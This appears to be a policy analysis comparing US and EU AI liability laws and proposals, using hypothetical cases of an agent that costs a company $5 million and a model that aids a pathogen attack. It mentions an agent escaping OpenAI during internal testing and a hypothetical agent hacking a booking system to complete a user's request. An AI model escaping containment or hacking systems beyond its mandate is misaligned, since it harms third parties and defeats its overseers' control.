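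If a developer is insolvent or outside the reach of American courts, the business that deployed its model may have to pay instead. This would give businesses a reason to avoid untested models from poor or foreign developers. Foreign developers would also have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. The law would apply to harm that occurred before Congress passed it, so developers might respond before it took effect.

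Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, the claimant has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence. If a case is so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant has shown that they are likely. American victims of a pathogen attack have no comparable help proving causation.

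The directive normally excuses a manufacturer if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough, so a developer that skipped an established test could not use this defence if the test would have revealed the danger. EU countries can remove the defence in some circumstances, so the rules may differ somewhat between them.

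### Required tests and liability together

The draft SAFE AI Act would both require testing and impose liability. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline in November 2026, and Targeted News Service dates the full discussion draft to 2 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

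The government would run the tests, so a developer could not skip them to keep evidence out of court, and a start-up would face the same tests as Alphabet. Testing before internal use could also catch an agent like the one that escaped from OpenAI in 2026, long before anyone planned to release it.

Liability would still give the developer a reason to worry about dangers the evaluators missed. That reason would be weaker under a negligence standard, because the developer could tell the jury that the government's experts had found nothing wrong.

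Much also depends on whose intentions count. If a user asks an agent for a place in a full fitness class and the agent hacks the booking system, neither the user nor the developer intended the hacking. If a criminal asks a model for help with a pathogen and gets it, the criminal intended the result, and the model may have taken no action against anyone. Liability for unintended actions fits the first case much better than the second, so preventing misuse would depend mostly on the tests.

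*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the federal bill as a floor that leaves states free to adopt stronger protections. A state could therefore add the ARCH Act's strict liability for catastrophes, which would cover misuse. The federal bill would also impose civil penalties for violations, so a developer could be fined even if nobody was hurt.

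Hashim and colleagues consider delay the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. A company that releases a major model every six months would release three in that time.

Two competing bills rely on private, independent verification organisations for testing that the SAFE AI Act assigns to government evaluators. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Private evaluators may be easier to recruit, but developers might favour lenient ones if they could choose among them.

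Trahan has put liability in a separate draft, the CLAIM Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. If Congress passed both the CLAIM Act and the FRONTIER Act, together they would do much the same as the SAFE AI Act, but with weaker testing.

### An agent that costs a company $5 million

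Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. But experts warn that existing American law may not cover rogue agents, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The company in the first case could therefore have to bear its $5 million loss itself.

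| Law or proposal | Who pays | What the company must prove | What testing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Developer only if existing law makes it liable, because the loss is below the threshold | An existing claim, such as negligence | Nothing under the Act |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Same, because the shield covers only critical harms | An existing claim | Nothing under the bill |
| Extra damages for not testing | Developer, if existing law makes it liable | An existing claim, and the failure to test | An untested developer pays more |
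| AI LEAD Act | Developer, if the company can use the Act | Carelessness or a defect, and causation | Good tests help to show care |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer | That the model's unintended action harmed it | Government tests the model before use |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody under the directive | Only people can claim, not companies | Nothing for this loss |

The ARCH Act would apply if the company ran critical infrastructure and the attack significantly disrupted it, because that part of the definition has no minimum cost. An attack on a water company could therefore lead to strict liability even if it caused only $5 million in losses, while an attack on a chain of clothes shops that caused $900 million in losses would not.

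The AI LEAD Act is more promising than existing tort law in that it counts financial injury as harm. It lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue, but does not clearly give companies the same right, even though its headings refer to harm to businesses. Several of its tests for a defect depend on sale or distribution, as existing products liability law does, so they might not cover an agent that escaped during internal testing, as OpenAI's did.

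Hawley has since joined Senator Chris Murphy in proposing a law aimed at this kind of case. It would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Criminal liability could deter managers even when the loss is small or their company has little money.

The prospect of paying damages for losses this small would give a developer little reason to do much testing. If the chance of the break-in were 10%, then even with doubled damages the developer's expected liability would be $1 million, less than the $5 million price of the test in the earlier example. The developer would buy the test only if it expected many such losses or feared a much larger one. A government that regarded the break-in as a warning of something worse would have a better reason to require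 the test.

### A model that helps to kill 200 people

In the pathogen case, the harm is large enough to trigger the ARCH Act and the Illinois shield, which lead to opposite results.

| Law or proposal | Who pays | What the families must prove | What testing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | All frontier developers that contributed to the model | That the model caused the deaths | Nothing about what the developer owes |
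| Illinois SB 3444 | Nobody, if the developer qualifies for the shield | Recklessness, intent or a missed condition, as well as an existing claim | Following a published test plan helps to earn the shield |
| Extra damages for not testing | Developer, if existing law makes it liable | An existing claim, and the failure to test | An untested developer pays more |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, or the deployer if the developer can't pay | Carelessness or a defect, and causation | Poor testing can count as carelessness |
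| SAFE AI Act draft | Uncertain, because the criminal intended the harm | An unintended action by the model, or a claim under state law | Government can block the release |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Developer, or the importer if the developer is outside the EU | A defect and causation, with help from presumptions | Skipping a required test can create a presumption of a defect |

The AI LEAD Act's strict liability rule covers products that are unreasonably dangerous when people misuse them in a foreseeable way. A developer that had warned about bioweapons would struggle to argue that using its model to make one was unforeseeable. But victims' families would still have to prove that the model was defective, and the developer could reply that the model had answered ordinary scientific questions correctly.

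Suppose an untested model has a 1% chance of leading to this attack, and $5 million of testing and simple safeguards would halve that chance. If the developer could pay in full and families were certain to prove their case, the ARCH Act would lead it to spend the $5 million, because doing so would save $10 million in expected damages. If families could prove causation only 40% of the time, the developer would expect to pay $8 million without the precautions and $9 million with them, including the $5 million, so it would skip them.

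Doubling the damages for untested developers would raise the cost of skipping the precautions to $16 million, so the developer would take them. Under the Illinois shield, a developer that qualified without the precautions would expect to pay nothing and have no financial reason to add them. A law that required the precautions and kept strict liability would cost the developer $1 million more than the ARCH Act alone and prevent $10 million of expected harm.
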